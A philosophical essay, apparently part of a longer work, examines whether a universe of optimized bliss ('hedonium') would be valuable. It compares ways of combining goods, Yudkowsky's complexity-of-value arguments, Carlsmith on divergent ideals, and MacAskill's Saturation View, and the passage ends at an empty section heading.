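Bramble offers another answer, using Fred Feldman's character Porky, a man who spends a long and happy life having sex with pigs. Porky's life doesn't seem very good, no matter how long it lasts. Bramble argues that a pleasure adds to a person's lifetime well-being only if it brings a new kind of pleasure into her life. Bodily pleasures soon repeat themselves, while love, learning and art keep supplying new ones. He accepts that a familiar morning coffee can still be useful, because it refreshes us and helps us reach new pleasures.

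On Bramble's rule, the oyster stops gaining anything early in its endless life. The rule's implications for hedonium depend on how we count subjects. If one mind experiences every flash of bliss in a computer, only the first flash benefits it. If each flash belongs to a new mind, every flash is a benefit, and the total is as large as it would be without the rule. A builder who accepted the rule would therefore make many brief minds, whereas a critical-level view favors a few long-lived ones. The rule concerns variety within a life, so it leaves open whether variety across lives matters.

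### Futures full of happiness machines

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the disagreement between hedonists and objective-list theorists to entire futures. They imagine a future full of happiness machines, which are always in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. They say an objective-list theorist might think this future had lost almost everything of value.

They also consider the opposite mistake, in which only conscious experience matters but our descendants fill the universe with lives of striving, achievement, understanding, beauty and friendship. Those lives would waste an enormous amount of resources that could have supported happiness machines. The people living them might never suspect this, since they would be happy and have most of what they wanted.

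The two mistakes are opposites, but they rest on different grounds. A hedonist values only pleasure, so she has a direct reason to call the rich lives wasteful, whereas an objective-list theorist who counts pleasure as a good has to rely on a rule for combining it with the other goods.

### Adding the goods

Averaging and multiplying still give very different results if a builder gives each blissful mind a little knowledge, achievement and friendship. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mind scores 1 for pleasure and 0.01 for each of the other three goods. The average is

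(1 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.2575,

while the product is

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

The averaging theorist gives hedonium only a quarter because each good's score is capped at 1 and hedonium contains one of the four goods. Suppose instead that goods have no upper limit, and that one unit of resources can produce either 1,000 units of pleasure as hedonium or a rich life with 1 unit each of pleasure, knowledge, achievement and friendship. A pluralist who adds the units gets 1,000 for hedonium and 4 for the rich life, so she values hedonium 250 times as much.

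She could give the other goods more weight, but a unit of knowledge, achievement or friendship would have to be worth 333 units of pleasure just to make the rich life as good as the hedonium. For the hedonium to be only a thousandth as good as the rich life, each would have to be worth about 333,000. She might also find that another good was easier to produce than bliss. If a unit of resources could yield 2,000 units of friendship between very simple minds, she should fill the universe with such minds instead.

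Wolfgang Schwarz defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, though he says this seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. A critic might deny that well-being comes in units. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) observes that some properties, such as mass, come in amounts that we can add, while others, such as beauty, don't seem to. If well-being is like beauty in this respect, the ratio of 250 to 1 is meaningless. But the critic would then have trouble saying that hedonium achieves only a thousandth of the possible value, since that also requires measurement.

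### Capping each good

A cap on how much pleasure can add to a future's value would stop hedonium from ranking highest through quantity alone. If each of the four goods can contribute at most a quarter of the total, a universe with nothing but pleasure scores 0.25. That is low, but few people would call a quarter of everything worth having nearly worthless. To bring the score down to 0.001, the theorist must limit pleasure to a thousandth of the total. She would then have to accept that a universe with every other good but no pleasure is worth 0.999, which is hard to believe.

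She also has to decide where the cap applies. If it applies to each life, a builder can avoid it by dividing the same bliss among more minds, keeping each below the limit. If it applies to the whole universe, it may make no practical difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the universe probably contains a vast number of other civilizations. Ours could change the total only slightly, and a curve that levels off is nearly straight over so small a range, so the theorist would be back to something close to a plain sum.

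She could avoid this by capping only the value our own civilization adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views face major problems, partly because they leave out how much value exists elsewhere. The cap would also have to be low enough for us to get close to it. A comparatively small civilization could then achieve most of the possible value, and what happened in the remaining galaxies would matter much less.

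### Multiplying them

Multiplication gives the verdict that most opponents of hedonium want. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of *N* factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is always 0.5, but the expected value of the future is

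(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2^−*N*.

With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. Half of all futures score below 0.01. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent scores about 0.48.

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw their evidence partly from individual lives. Someone might have good relationships, enough money and work she enjoys, but also chronic pain. They suggest that her well-being may be much closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. But health and money are mostly causes of well-being, not parts of it. Pain hurts her and can also spoil her work and friendships, so her total may be low even if we only add these losses and don't multiply anything.

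Multiplication has the technical advantage that the theorist doesn't need to know how much friendship is worth a unit of pleasure. Doubling every friendship score doubles every product, which leaves the ranking of futures unchanged. However, the same ranking can fit very different views of how bad hedonium is. Taking the fourth root of each product keeps futures in the same order but raises the score for our blissful mind from 0.000001 to about 0.03. Certain hedonium is then as good as a chance of about 3 percent, rather than one in a million, of the best future, with extinction otherwise.

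The results also depend on whether we multiply the goods of a whole world or those of each life. Suppose we multiply world totals in the earlier example, where hedonium produces 1,000 units of pleasure and no other goods. If a fraction *h* of the resources becomes hedonium and the rest supports rich lives, the value of the world is proportional to

(1,000*h* + 1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*)³.

This is greatest when *h*, the share of resources turned into hedonium, is about 0.25. That world would be about 106 times as good as a world with only rich lives, which would therefore achieve less than 1 percent of the possible value. A universe of pure hedonium would still be worthless.

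To avoid this, an opponent of hedonium can multiply the goods within each life and then add up the lives. But a mouse has no achievements and perhaps no friends, so on this method its pleasures would add nothing to its well-being. The same would be true of a newborn baby's comfort, yet most people think that pleasure benefits both.

Suffering is an even harder case. If pain is negative pleasure, a mind in extreme agony might score −1,000 for pleasure and 0.01 for each of the other goods, for a product of −0.001. Its agony would hardly matter because it had so little else in its life. That is absurd, since we don't think a tortured animal is better off for having no friends. If a second good could also be negative, for instance because friends had betrayed the victim, the product would be positive. So the theorist has to multiply only the good things and add suffering separately, and then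 explain why agony is terrible on its own when bliss on its own is nearly worthless.

### Making pleasure depend on other goods

Hybrid theories explain more directly why bliss might be worth little by itself. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes a kind that Parfit considered, on which something benefits a person only if it is on the list of goods and she enjoys or wants it. Robert Adams, Shelly Kagan and Susan Wolf have defended versions of this idea. On such a view, a scholar who hates every minute of her research doesn't benefit from her knowledge, nor does a mind benefit from bliss that isn't about anything.

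These theories don't need to multiply scores. They follow the philosopher G. E. Moore's principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. They can also accommodate the mouse, if food or play is good for a mouse and it enjoys them. But the builder could then make minds that enjoy some simple good, so a hybrid theorist has to say how good the object of enjoyment must be.

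Alternatively, pleasure might count only in a life that has enough of the other goods. Fletcher leaves open whether some goods are necessary for a good life, no matter how much a person has of the rest. With a low threshold, the builder would still produce more good by making minds optimized for pleasure. Suppose each mind needed ten times as many resources to have one friend and one modest project. Each unit of resources would still produce 100 units of pleasure, compared with 4 units of all goods from a rich life. To change this result, the threshold would have to be high enough that meeting it takes something like a full human life.

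A less strict rule would discount pleasure in lives without other goods instead of ignoring it. Even if hedonium kept only 10 percent of its value, it would still beat the rich life by 25 to 1. The rich life would come out ahead only if hedonium kept less than 0.4 percent.

The table applies the main rules to one unit of resources. It assumes that one blissful mind uses the whole unit and has 1,000 units of pleasure and 0.01 units of every other good, while one rich life has 1 unit of every good.

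| Rule | Blissful mind | Rich life | Verdict on the bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the goods | 1,000.03 | 4 | 250 times as good |
| Add them, with each capped at 1 per life | 1.03 | 4 | About a quarter as good |
| Multiply them within each life | 0.001 | 1 | A thousandth as good |
| Count pleasure only if every other good reaches 0.5 | 0.03 | 4 | Less than a hundredth as good |

Under the last two rules, a builder has reason both to make rich lives more pleasurable and to avoid creating lives of bare bliss. If someone with a rich life had ten times as much pleasure and kept all her other goods, her life would be ten times as good under the third rule. The best future would then contain people much happier than anyone alive now.

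### Goods that survive when nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* describes a future in which technology has solved every practical problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss artificial bliss too quickly. A person could walk through the woods at sunrise feeling the combined joy of a first child's birth and a great scientific discovery, then feel a different mixture that afternoon. Technology could also give her a powerful sense of meaning, but an objective-list theorist will ask whether her life contains anything meaningful besides that sense.

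Knowledge and beauty are fairly easy to keep in such a future. Even if machines had made every important discovery, people could still learn and admire the results. Engineers could improve people's minds so that they appreciated art far beyond what humans can follow now. Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art, but he thinks smaller pleasures last. A cup of tea on one's 200th birthday may be worth as much as one a century earlier.

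Achievement is harder to preserve, because a machine could do almost anything better. Games help, since someone who takes a helicopter to the top of Everest hasn't climbed it. For people who want to make a difference to someone else, Bostrom suggests an arrangement in which one person pledges to be sad unless another reaches the summit. The reviewer finds this gimmicky. Bostrom's last suggestion is ritual and tradition, since a robot can't fast on a believer's behalf, and perhaps only a grandchild can honor a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her.

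Astral Codex Ten doubts that even games would survive. If a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift after years of perfect training, there would be little point in holding the contest. Once people could buy new bodies, the richest competitor might buy the best one. The reviewer also wonders what would be left of faith if everyone knew which religion was true.

These doubts matter most to a theorist who multiplies the scores for each good. Suppose people in the varied future score 0.9 for pleasure, knowledge and friendship but only 0.05 for achievement, because nothing they do is difficult or necessary. Their average is about 0.69, but their product is less than 0.04. Multiplying would then make the varied future nearly worthless, as it does hedonium.

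She could reply that a hard climb is an achievement even if nobody needed the climber to reach the top. Bostrom also mentions zones where the technology would be absent, so a climber who fell would really die. That would restore the danger and perhaps some of the achievement, but people would sometimes die in accidents their civilization could easily have prevented.

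## The claim that human values are too complex for one good

Objective-list theorists think knowledge would be good for us even if nobody had ever cared about it. Defenders of complexity of value think knowledge belongs in a good future because people value it on reflection. They ask what we would still value after learning more and thinking through our conflicts, and they deny that the answer reduces to one quantity such as happiness.

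The best-known defender of this claim is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and developed it in essays for the blog Overcoming Bias. He wanted to know what goals someone could safely give a very powerful AI, but his argument also applies to any civilization that can rearrange galaxies.

His later summary, Arbital's *Complexity of value*, borrows the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including friendship, truth, pleasure, a just distribution of goods, harmony in the objects we contemplate, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these are not obviously good for any particular person, so the view is broader than a theory of well-being. A list of a few dozen words also doesn't fully describe these values. Someone who had never met a human would need a very long explanation of which relationships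 count as friendships. The Alignment Forum therefore states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If human values need a long program, even a theory with six goods may be too simple.

### Why people have many separate values

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls telling the futurist Greg Stock that he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery. Stock replied that the pills would be far more fun than science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be and said he would make sure never to take them.

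He grants that happiness plays a part in most of our choices, but argues that reducing all value to happiness requires showing that it is the only result we care about, not just the most important one. He gives the example of taking ibuprofen so that he can finish a blog post. He values the relief from his headache, but he may have taken the drug mainly for the sake of the post. He adds that if happiness were our only reason for acting, it would be hard to explain why we care about other people's happiness. This point works against someone who thinks we pursue only our own happiness, but a hedonist who accepts the total view already counts everyone's.

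Yudkowsky thinks a discovery has full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it, a view similar to hybrid theories of well-being. He sees no value in discoveries that nobody enjoys, or in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a locked room. He also cares how people reach their states of mind. If a hidden manipulator had arranged their lives, he would think less of the result, even if they never found out.

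*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains where human values came from. Natural selection favors traits that spread the genes behind them, but it could not build animals that worked out how to spread their genes. It gave them rewards for things that had usually helped, such as sugar, sex, allies and useful truths. When humans became able to plan, they planned to get those things, whether or not they led to children. This is why people use contraception and listen to Bach. Evolution's single criterion had broken into "a thousand shards of desire", and there had been no selection for those desires to form a unified whole.

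A hedonist could reply that if sugar, friends and truths all attract us by feeling good, our many desires might serve one final value, pleasure. Research showing that people can want things without liking them counts against this, though a craving without pleasure is a poor example of something worth having.

### How one missing value could ruin a future

Yudkowsky next argues that a value missing from a powerful optimizer's goals is likely to be lost. Giving people a little more freedom often makes them happier, so someone with limited power who cares only about happiness may promote freedom. With full power, that person would have more effective ways to produce happiness. Arbital describes the likely result as a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Freedom disappears, even though no one is hostile to it, because it uses resources that could produce more happiness.

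In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that losing just one value can make a future worthless. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It replays one superb experience until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

Suppose this mind can choose among a thousand different moments and has time for a thousand. Judged by all its other values, the best moment scores 100, the worst 90 and the average 95. Living each moment once gives 95,000, while replaying the best one gives 100,000, so the mind replays it. Now suppose a person who does get bored judges the same two plans, and each repetition is worth half as much to her as the one before. She still gives the varied plan 95,000, but she gives the replay less than 200, however long it lasts. The replay is therefore about 5 percent better than the varied plan by the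 mind's standards and more than 99 percent worse by hers.

That result depends on how much boredom matters. If each repetition kept 90 percent of the original moment's value, the replay would be worth about 90,000, or 95 percent of the varied plan's value. Someone can therefore dislike repetition without agreeing that it ruins a future. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that repetition remove nearly all the value of what is repeated.

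The best moment need not resemble hedonium, and might involve friends, danger and a difficult puzzle. If the mind also values genuine discovery, it may be unable to replay some of its best moments without erasing its memory or letting a new mind make the discovery each time, because nobody can discover the same thing twice. Leaving out one value may do less damage than Yudkowsky suggests, since other values can partly make up for it.

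*Value is Fragile* also describes a mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, and so becomes its own experience machine. In another case, a mind makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure this case is possible. A hedonist would agree with him that such a universe has no value, but would reject his verdict on the other two cases.

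### What boredom covers

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) points out that we don't want to tire of breathing, or of changing our beliefs when we see new evidence, but we do want to tire of playing one level of a video game forever, even if the colors change slightly each time. He suggests that we should seek novelty between these extremes, in activities that can teach us something new.

He argues that humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, but that not every intelligent being would. Any efficient agent has to explore, because it might find something better than what it has. But exploration becomes less useful as the remaining improvements get smaller, so an agent that explored only to find improvements would eventually settle on the best thing it had found. Aliens like this might spend their whole history on the most exciting level of the most exciting game, or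 turn themselves into hedonium.

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the essay, asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He said that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and that those who want a new car may want it for the status. Another reader replied that these people's lives still vary a good deal, and that they would find repetition like that in a video game unbearable. A third saw no reason not to become hedonium once nobody else needed help. Yudkowsky's claim that people want novelty may therefore be true of most people but not everyone.

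Boredom also concerns what happens within one mind. People don't mind that millions of others have enjoyed the same song, and a hedonium mind without memory could not get bored. To condemn hedonium spread over countless minds, he needs a value that applies to the world as a whole, and we can't infer from ordinary boredom whether identical copies add value.

### From many desires to many goods

The fact that people want many different things does not show that many different things are valuable. Hedonists can accept everything Yudkowsky says about human motivation and add that most of the things we desire have no value in themselves. His evolutionary account might even help them, because it invites a debunking argument against the love of novelty. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that arguments of this kind support drastic revisions to human values.

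Yudkowsky responds "So what?" to the point that our tastes evolved. He argues that we have no standpoint outside our values from which to approve or reject them, and that evolution also produced the standards by which we find endless replication dull. He could add that evolution gave us pleasure too, so a hedonist who wants to exempt pleasure from doubts about evolved values needs something like Sinhababu's argument from introspection.

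Hedonists might also say that one simple principle explains our varied intuitions. Newton showed that a single law covers the tides, falling apples and the orbits of planets, which had looked like separate subjects. Similarly, friendship, knowledge and freedom might all seem valuable because they tend to produce happiness.

Arbital suggests a way to test such proposals. If we valued freedom only as a means to happiness, we should be content to give it up whenever something else produced more happiness. Most of us are not, so freedom does not seem to be only a means. This is a good test of what we value, but hedonists can deny that it shows what is valuable by debunking our attachment to freedom, as they do our attachment to friendship and knowledge.

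Another argument against a simple principle is mathematical. Most long strings of data have no short description, because short descriptions are much rarer than long ones. According to Arbital, fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes could be compressed even to 990. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Fake Utility Functions* that we should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple formula than a large computer file into 10 bits. This argument is weak unless our values resemble a string picked at random. A record of the planets' motions would also fill a large file, but it can be compressed. Arbital accepts that good reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. The stronger evidence that values lack such a core is that philosophers have proposed many simple principles and most people still find exceptions to each.

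### Whether reflection would simplify our values

People do give up values when they think about them. One reader of *Value is Fragile*, quoted in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, points out that evolution made us most motivated when we have an enemy to fear and hate, and that many of us would gladly lose this trait. Our evolved values conflict, and moral progress consists partly in deciding which should take priority. A hedonist may hope that this process will leave happiness as the only value. Yudkowsky can reply that getting rid of hatred still leaves many other values. His 2011 paper "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures" (also published in shorter form as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*) treats detailed human values as the starting point for reflection, not as its final result. He therefore has to predict that reflection will leave them complex,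 and nobody has yet reflected far enough to test this.

Values that always remain complex might still favor a simple future. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), Wei Dai imagines an alien with all our values and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with hedonium. The alien would live much as we do until it had enough power to satisfy that desire, and would then produce a very simple universe.

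Suppose someone has ten separate values, and one galaxy each is enough to satisfy nine of them completely. Only her desire for more pleasure has no limit. If she controls 20 billion galaxies, she will devote nine to her other values and turn the rest into hedonium. Her values are complex, yet an optimized-pleasure future with a small reserve satisfies them almost perfectly. Wei Dai suspects that humans might be somewhat like her, because few of our values would keep benefiting from more resources.

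The argument from complexity to the worthlessness of hedonium has a serious gap, because complexity alone does not condemn an optimized-pleasure future. The case against that future depends on how values combine, as it does for objective-list theorists. Wei Dai notes that his own reasoning assumes values add up. If pleasure is instead worth little to someone without friendship or novelty alongside it, she would have to supply those in every galaxy.

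### Phone numbers and phone books

Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* quotes Yudkowsky's use of a phone number to illustrate the fragility of value. If you dial nine of his ten digits correctly, you will not reach someone 90 percent similar to him. Arbital applies the same idea to a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness. A powerful optimizer with only 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value rather than 95 percent of it.

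But someone who loses one number from a phone book can still call everybody else. The right comparison depends on the value. Consciousness is like a digit in a phone number, because without it there is nobody for whom anything else could matter. A taste for adventure may be more like an entry in a phone book, because many people live without adventure and still have friends and knowledge. Yudkowsky claims only that losing some values would ruin everything, so he has to defend each case separately. The cases he picks leave out something large, which makes them weaker evidence that a small error in an otherwise complete set of values would be disastrous.

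Hedonium leaves out almost everything on Frankena's list. Even if a future could lack a few of these goods and still be good, one that keeps a single item out of dozens could still be poor. An opponent of hedonium therefore doesn't need the strongest form of the fragility claim, that losing even one value would ruin the future.

### What changes with moral realism

Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone wants, and anti-realists deny this. In a comment on Wei Dai's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that anti-realism fits well with complexity. If value depends on human psychology, it will inherit its complexity. Realism fits better with simplicity, because a realist who adds dozens of unrelated goods to the basic facts of the universe needs more evidence than one who adds a single good.

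For a realist, the step from desires to goods is the weak step in the argument, so a realist who believes in complex value needs other support for each proposed good, as objective-list theorists do. An anti-realist does not need that step, because on her view there is no further fact about whether the values she holds on reflection are right.

This weakens her conclusion. She can call hedonium nearly worthless by her own standards, or by those most people share, but on her view a person who still wants it after full reflection has made no mistake. Arbital accepts that no one can establish complexity of value for certain without first settling what makes something valuable, for instance by appeal to reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases no longer conflict.

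Yudkowsky's position is hard to classify. In the same discussion he says that "moral" refers to fairness, freedom, life, happiness and similar things, and to what they would become after better reflection. Claims about these can be true or false, so he thinks someone who agrees with him could call herself a moral realist. On his view, an alien that ignored these things would not be concerned with morality at all, so it would not be disagreeing with us about it. Wei Dai objects that people are often unsure which of these values to accept as starting points, and that this seems to be the question moral inquiry should answer.

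Ord thought that Yudkowsky's readers were far too confident of anti-realism. In a survey he cites, 56.3 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward realism and 27.7 percent toward anti-realism. Another reader found that specialists on the nature of morality were more evenly divided, with 42.5 percent favoring realism and 38.2 percent anti-realism. Because experts are this divided, an argument for complexity that works only if anti-realism is true gives limited support to the verdict on hedonium.

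### When other people's best futures are worthless too

Anti-realism also raises the question of whose values the future should follow. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith argues that if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, the best future according to one person's values may be nearly worthless according to another's.

Carlsmith starts from a general argument for fragility known as extremal Goodhart. Suppose two ways of scoring outcomes agree closely on familiar cases. A weak optimizer that uses one will choose outcomes that also score well on the other. A very strong optimizer searches a far larger space, where the two scores may no longer agree, and the outcome it ranks highest may do no better on the other score than a random one. The argument isn't limited to differences between humans and machines. Carlsmith does not consider it airtight, because it doesn't explain when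 and why the agreement fails.

People's values differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life in an experience machine, both of which Yudkowsky says would destroy all value. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, think much like classical utilitarians and even read similar blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would produce bliss, while negative utilitarians would produce nothing at all. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so their ideal futures conflict even if they agree about what a good life is.

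Carlsmith asks whether hedonists would divide in the same way, with some wanting "hedonium-1" and others a slightly different "hedonium-2". They might, for example, divide over what pleasure is. To save resources, a hedonist who thinks pleasure is a felt quality might build only bliss that isn't about anything, while a follower of Feldman might build only minds that are pleased about something but feel no bliss. Each universe could be worthless by the other builder's standard, even though the two would agree about almost every pleasure in ordinary life.

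One way to avoid this conclusion is to predict that people would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky makes it harder to defend by arguing that failed predictions correct false beliefs but not values, so reflection could lead in many different directions. Carlsmith asks why this should be true of machines and not of people. A realist can say that careful thinkers would be drawn toward the same moral facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that agreement would also require people with power to reach an accurate view of the good and be motivated to act on it.

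Carlsmith does not conclude that the futures other people would create are worthless. Taken to its limit, the reasoning would imply that each of us should distrust even our future selves, whose values may change after a book or a love affair. He thinks a great many people would do far better than fill the universe with paperclips, and that much of the danger depends on the assumption that one agent has the power to arrange everything.

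If defenders of fragility hold that small differences in values ruin a future, they must accept that most people's ideal futures are nearly worthless by one another's standards, and that a varied future designed by someone else may be little better than hedonium. If they accept that small differences are tolerable, they can still object to hedonium for leaving out so much, but they can't condemn it just for departing from human values.

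## Whether identical copies of one experience add value

A critic who condemns a universe of hedonium for its sameness has to claim that the trillionth copy of an experience adds less value than the first. A hedonist who accepts the total view thinks it adds as much. Yudkowsky relied on ordinary boredom, which doesn't show that copies in separate minds lack value.

*The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft paper by William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, begins by comparing two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but he shows that two principles shared by almost all theories of population ethics imply that Homogeneity is better.

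Under the first principle, Pareto, one world is better than another with the same people if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Under the second, Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of people at each level of well-being.

Suppose Variety is a world containing only a sailor with a well-being of 98, a nun with 99 and a cellist with 100. In a second world, the lives of the sailor and the nun are just as they are in Variety, but their well-being is 100. By Pareto, the second world is better than Variety. A third world contains three identical cellists, each at 100. The second and third worlds both contain three people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good. The third world is therefore better than Variety.

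The proof works for any number of people and doesn't assume the total view. Someone who cares about average well-being, or who subtracts a critical level from each life, reaches the same conclusion. Anyone who prefers Variety has to count something besides how well off people are. MacAskill keeps restricted versions of both principles, which apply only when the two worlds contain the same kinds of lives. Under these versions, making the sailor happier as a sailor is still an improvement, but replacing him with a second cellist may not be neutral.

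### Whether a duplicate is a second experience

The proof assumes that three identical cellists have three experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. If Unification is true, a universe of perfectly uniform hedonium contains only one brief experience of bliss, so even a hedonist has no reason to build a second identical computer.

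Bostrom defends Duplication, the view that two identical brain states produce two experiences, by arguing that Unification, the view that they produce only one, has implausible implications. If Unification were true, copying the brain of someone in agony would cause no further pain. If the universe is also infinite, chance has probably produced every possible brain state somewhere, so nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure. Unification would also imply that your brain might produce experience at 10:32 tonight because it was in a state no other brain was ever in, then stop two minutes later because its new state had already occurred in a distant galaxy.

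Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science. Suppose the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In a big enough universe, some observers will measure 3.1, but far more will measure 2.7, which is why a reading of 2.7 is evidence for that temperature. If identical experiences merged into one, the two readings would be equally common. Most of his arguments show only that Unification would be unwelcome, but this one gives its defenders a problem to solve. The only defender he found in print was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who thought that all conscious life belongs to one person.

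A hedonist who accepted Unification could easily get around it by varying each copy slightly. MacAskill notes in *The Saturation View*, a follow-up post that answers readers' comments, that an exact copy would add nothing, but a copy in which one background object had a slightly different shade would count in full. The best universe would then contain an enormous number of almost identical experiences, which is not what critics of monoculture want.

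Even if identical copies add value, it is unclear how to count minds that are only partly separate. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire of a computer lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. On his account, the machine then runs two minds instead of one, because each half could respond to a different input without the other. If the insulation leaks a little, he thinks the machine may produce a fractional number of experiences. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that saves resources when making hedonium by letting many minds share most of their machinery. But on his earlier account, identical minds that share so much that they can't respond separately are not separate minds, so some of the savings would come from producing less bliss.

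Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, suggests that the amount of pleasure or pain in an experience may depend on how much the mind represents, not on how long the experience lasts. For a groggy patient, the moments of a painful operation may blur together so that four hours are no worse than two. If a mind can register a repeat as more of the same, without representing the experience again in full, replaying one flash of pleasure a million times in that mind might give it little more pleasure than playing it once. The suggestion is speculative, and a builder could avoid the problem by giving each flash to a new mind.

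### Reasons to value variety for its own sake

If duplicates are separate experiences, a critic of hedonium needs a reason to think they add less value. Chappell proposes a "diversity principle", on which things count for less the less distinct they are. To test it, he imagines a digital person about to be copied. Ninety-five copies will have the same future, and five will each have a different one. He asks whether she would rather improve the shared future or the five unusual ones. Choosing the five would show a strong commitment to the principle, but Chappell admits that intuitions about such cases are unclear.

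MacAskill offers four arguments. In the first, he imagines a moment of love or insight far better than anything people have felt so far. It never occurs, because the same resources could produce a different moment that is very slightly better, and the world consists only of repetitions of that second moment. He considers this a tremendous loss. He also cites the principle of plenitude, an idea found in Plato and Leibniz, that a perfectly good God would create many kinds of worthwhile beings and not only the best kind.

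Some readers feel no such loss. One commenter on *The Saturation View some responses* imagines choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either before, and would pick the better one every time. Another, on the EA Forum's summary of *The Saturation View*, compares two eternities of torture. In the first, the worst possible torture alternates with a slightly milder one, and in the second, the milder one continues alone. This commenter would choose the second because it involves less suffering, and doesn't care that the first is more varied.

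MacAskill's second argument starts from choices within a life. If offered an extremely long life, most people would rather have many different wonderful experiences than the same one repeated, even if they could never be bored. Some utilitarians evaluate a world by imagining that they will live every life in it, one after another. If variety is good within one life, this method implies that it is good across lives too.

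Hedonists can reject either step of this argument. At the first step, we may be counting boredom that the example excludes. At the second, a person can care how her own life unfolds as a whole without thinking that strangers' lives form a whole of the same kind. For instance, most people want their own lives to have a direction, but few want the universe arranged so that people who live later are happier at the expense of those who live earlier.

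The third argument is that the first instance of something can be worth more than later ones. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that experiences may be similar. But the replica and the later journeys were lesser achievements because the replica's maker had a design to copy and the later explorers had a route to follow. A second flash of bliss is as blissful as the first, and the value of each doesn't depend on achievement.

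The last argument is that valuing variety helps solve other problems in population ethics. One is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view's implication that however many excellent lives a world contains, a world with enough lives barely worth living is better. Another is fanaticism, which is preferring a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good to a guaranteed utopia. These are benefits of MacAskill's particular theory, and someone who accepts the total view's implications or has another way to avoid them has little reason to value variety on these grounds.

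MacAskill also considers two explanations of the preference for variety that would make it a mistake. We may have come to value variety for itself because it helps us learn and explore, or we may want it as a hedge because we don't know what is good. He accepts that variety has both uses but says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him when he sets them aside. This is an intuition, and he concedes that people who don't share it will probably find his theory unpersuasive.

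### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, each additional near-copy of an experience adds less value than the last, and the total value they can add is limited. The view can apply to whole lives, but MacAskill prefers to apply it to experiences.

Every experience has a type and a level of well-being. Its type is what the experience is like, such as joyful or awestruck, visual or auditory, simple or complex, but not how good it is. The types form a landscape in which similar types lie close together and each region has a size. MacAskill compares this landscape to a color wheel with a tiny lamp above each point. An experience sends current to the lamp at its own point and, more weakly, to the lamps nearby.

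The current arriving at a point *s* is the intensity there. For good experiences it is

*I*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ × *κ*(*d*(*t*ᵢ, *s*) / *R*(*u*ᵢ)),

where *u*ᵢ is the well-being in experience *i*, *t*ᵢ is its type, *d* is the distance between two types, and *R* is how far the experience reaches. The function *κ* falls from 1 at the experience's own point to 0 at the edge of its reach. Up to this stage the theory only adds, so twice as many copies produce twice the intensity.

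The difference from the total view comes in the next step. A function *φ* turns intensity into brightness. It always rises, but each further unit of intensity raises it by less, and it never passes 1. Each point also has a cap, *C*(*s*), on the value it can contribute. The value of the good experiences in a world is the brightness of every point multiplied by its cap and added up across the landscape:

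*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*(*s*)) d*s*.

By default, MacAskill calculates the disvalue of suffering in the same way and subtracts it. The caps have a finite total, which limits how good a world can be and so lets the theory avoid fanaticism. If a future worth 1 percent of the maximum is guaranteed, a gamble between something better and nothing can beat it only if the chance of winning is more than 1 percent.

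### A landscape of nine types

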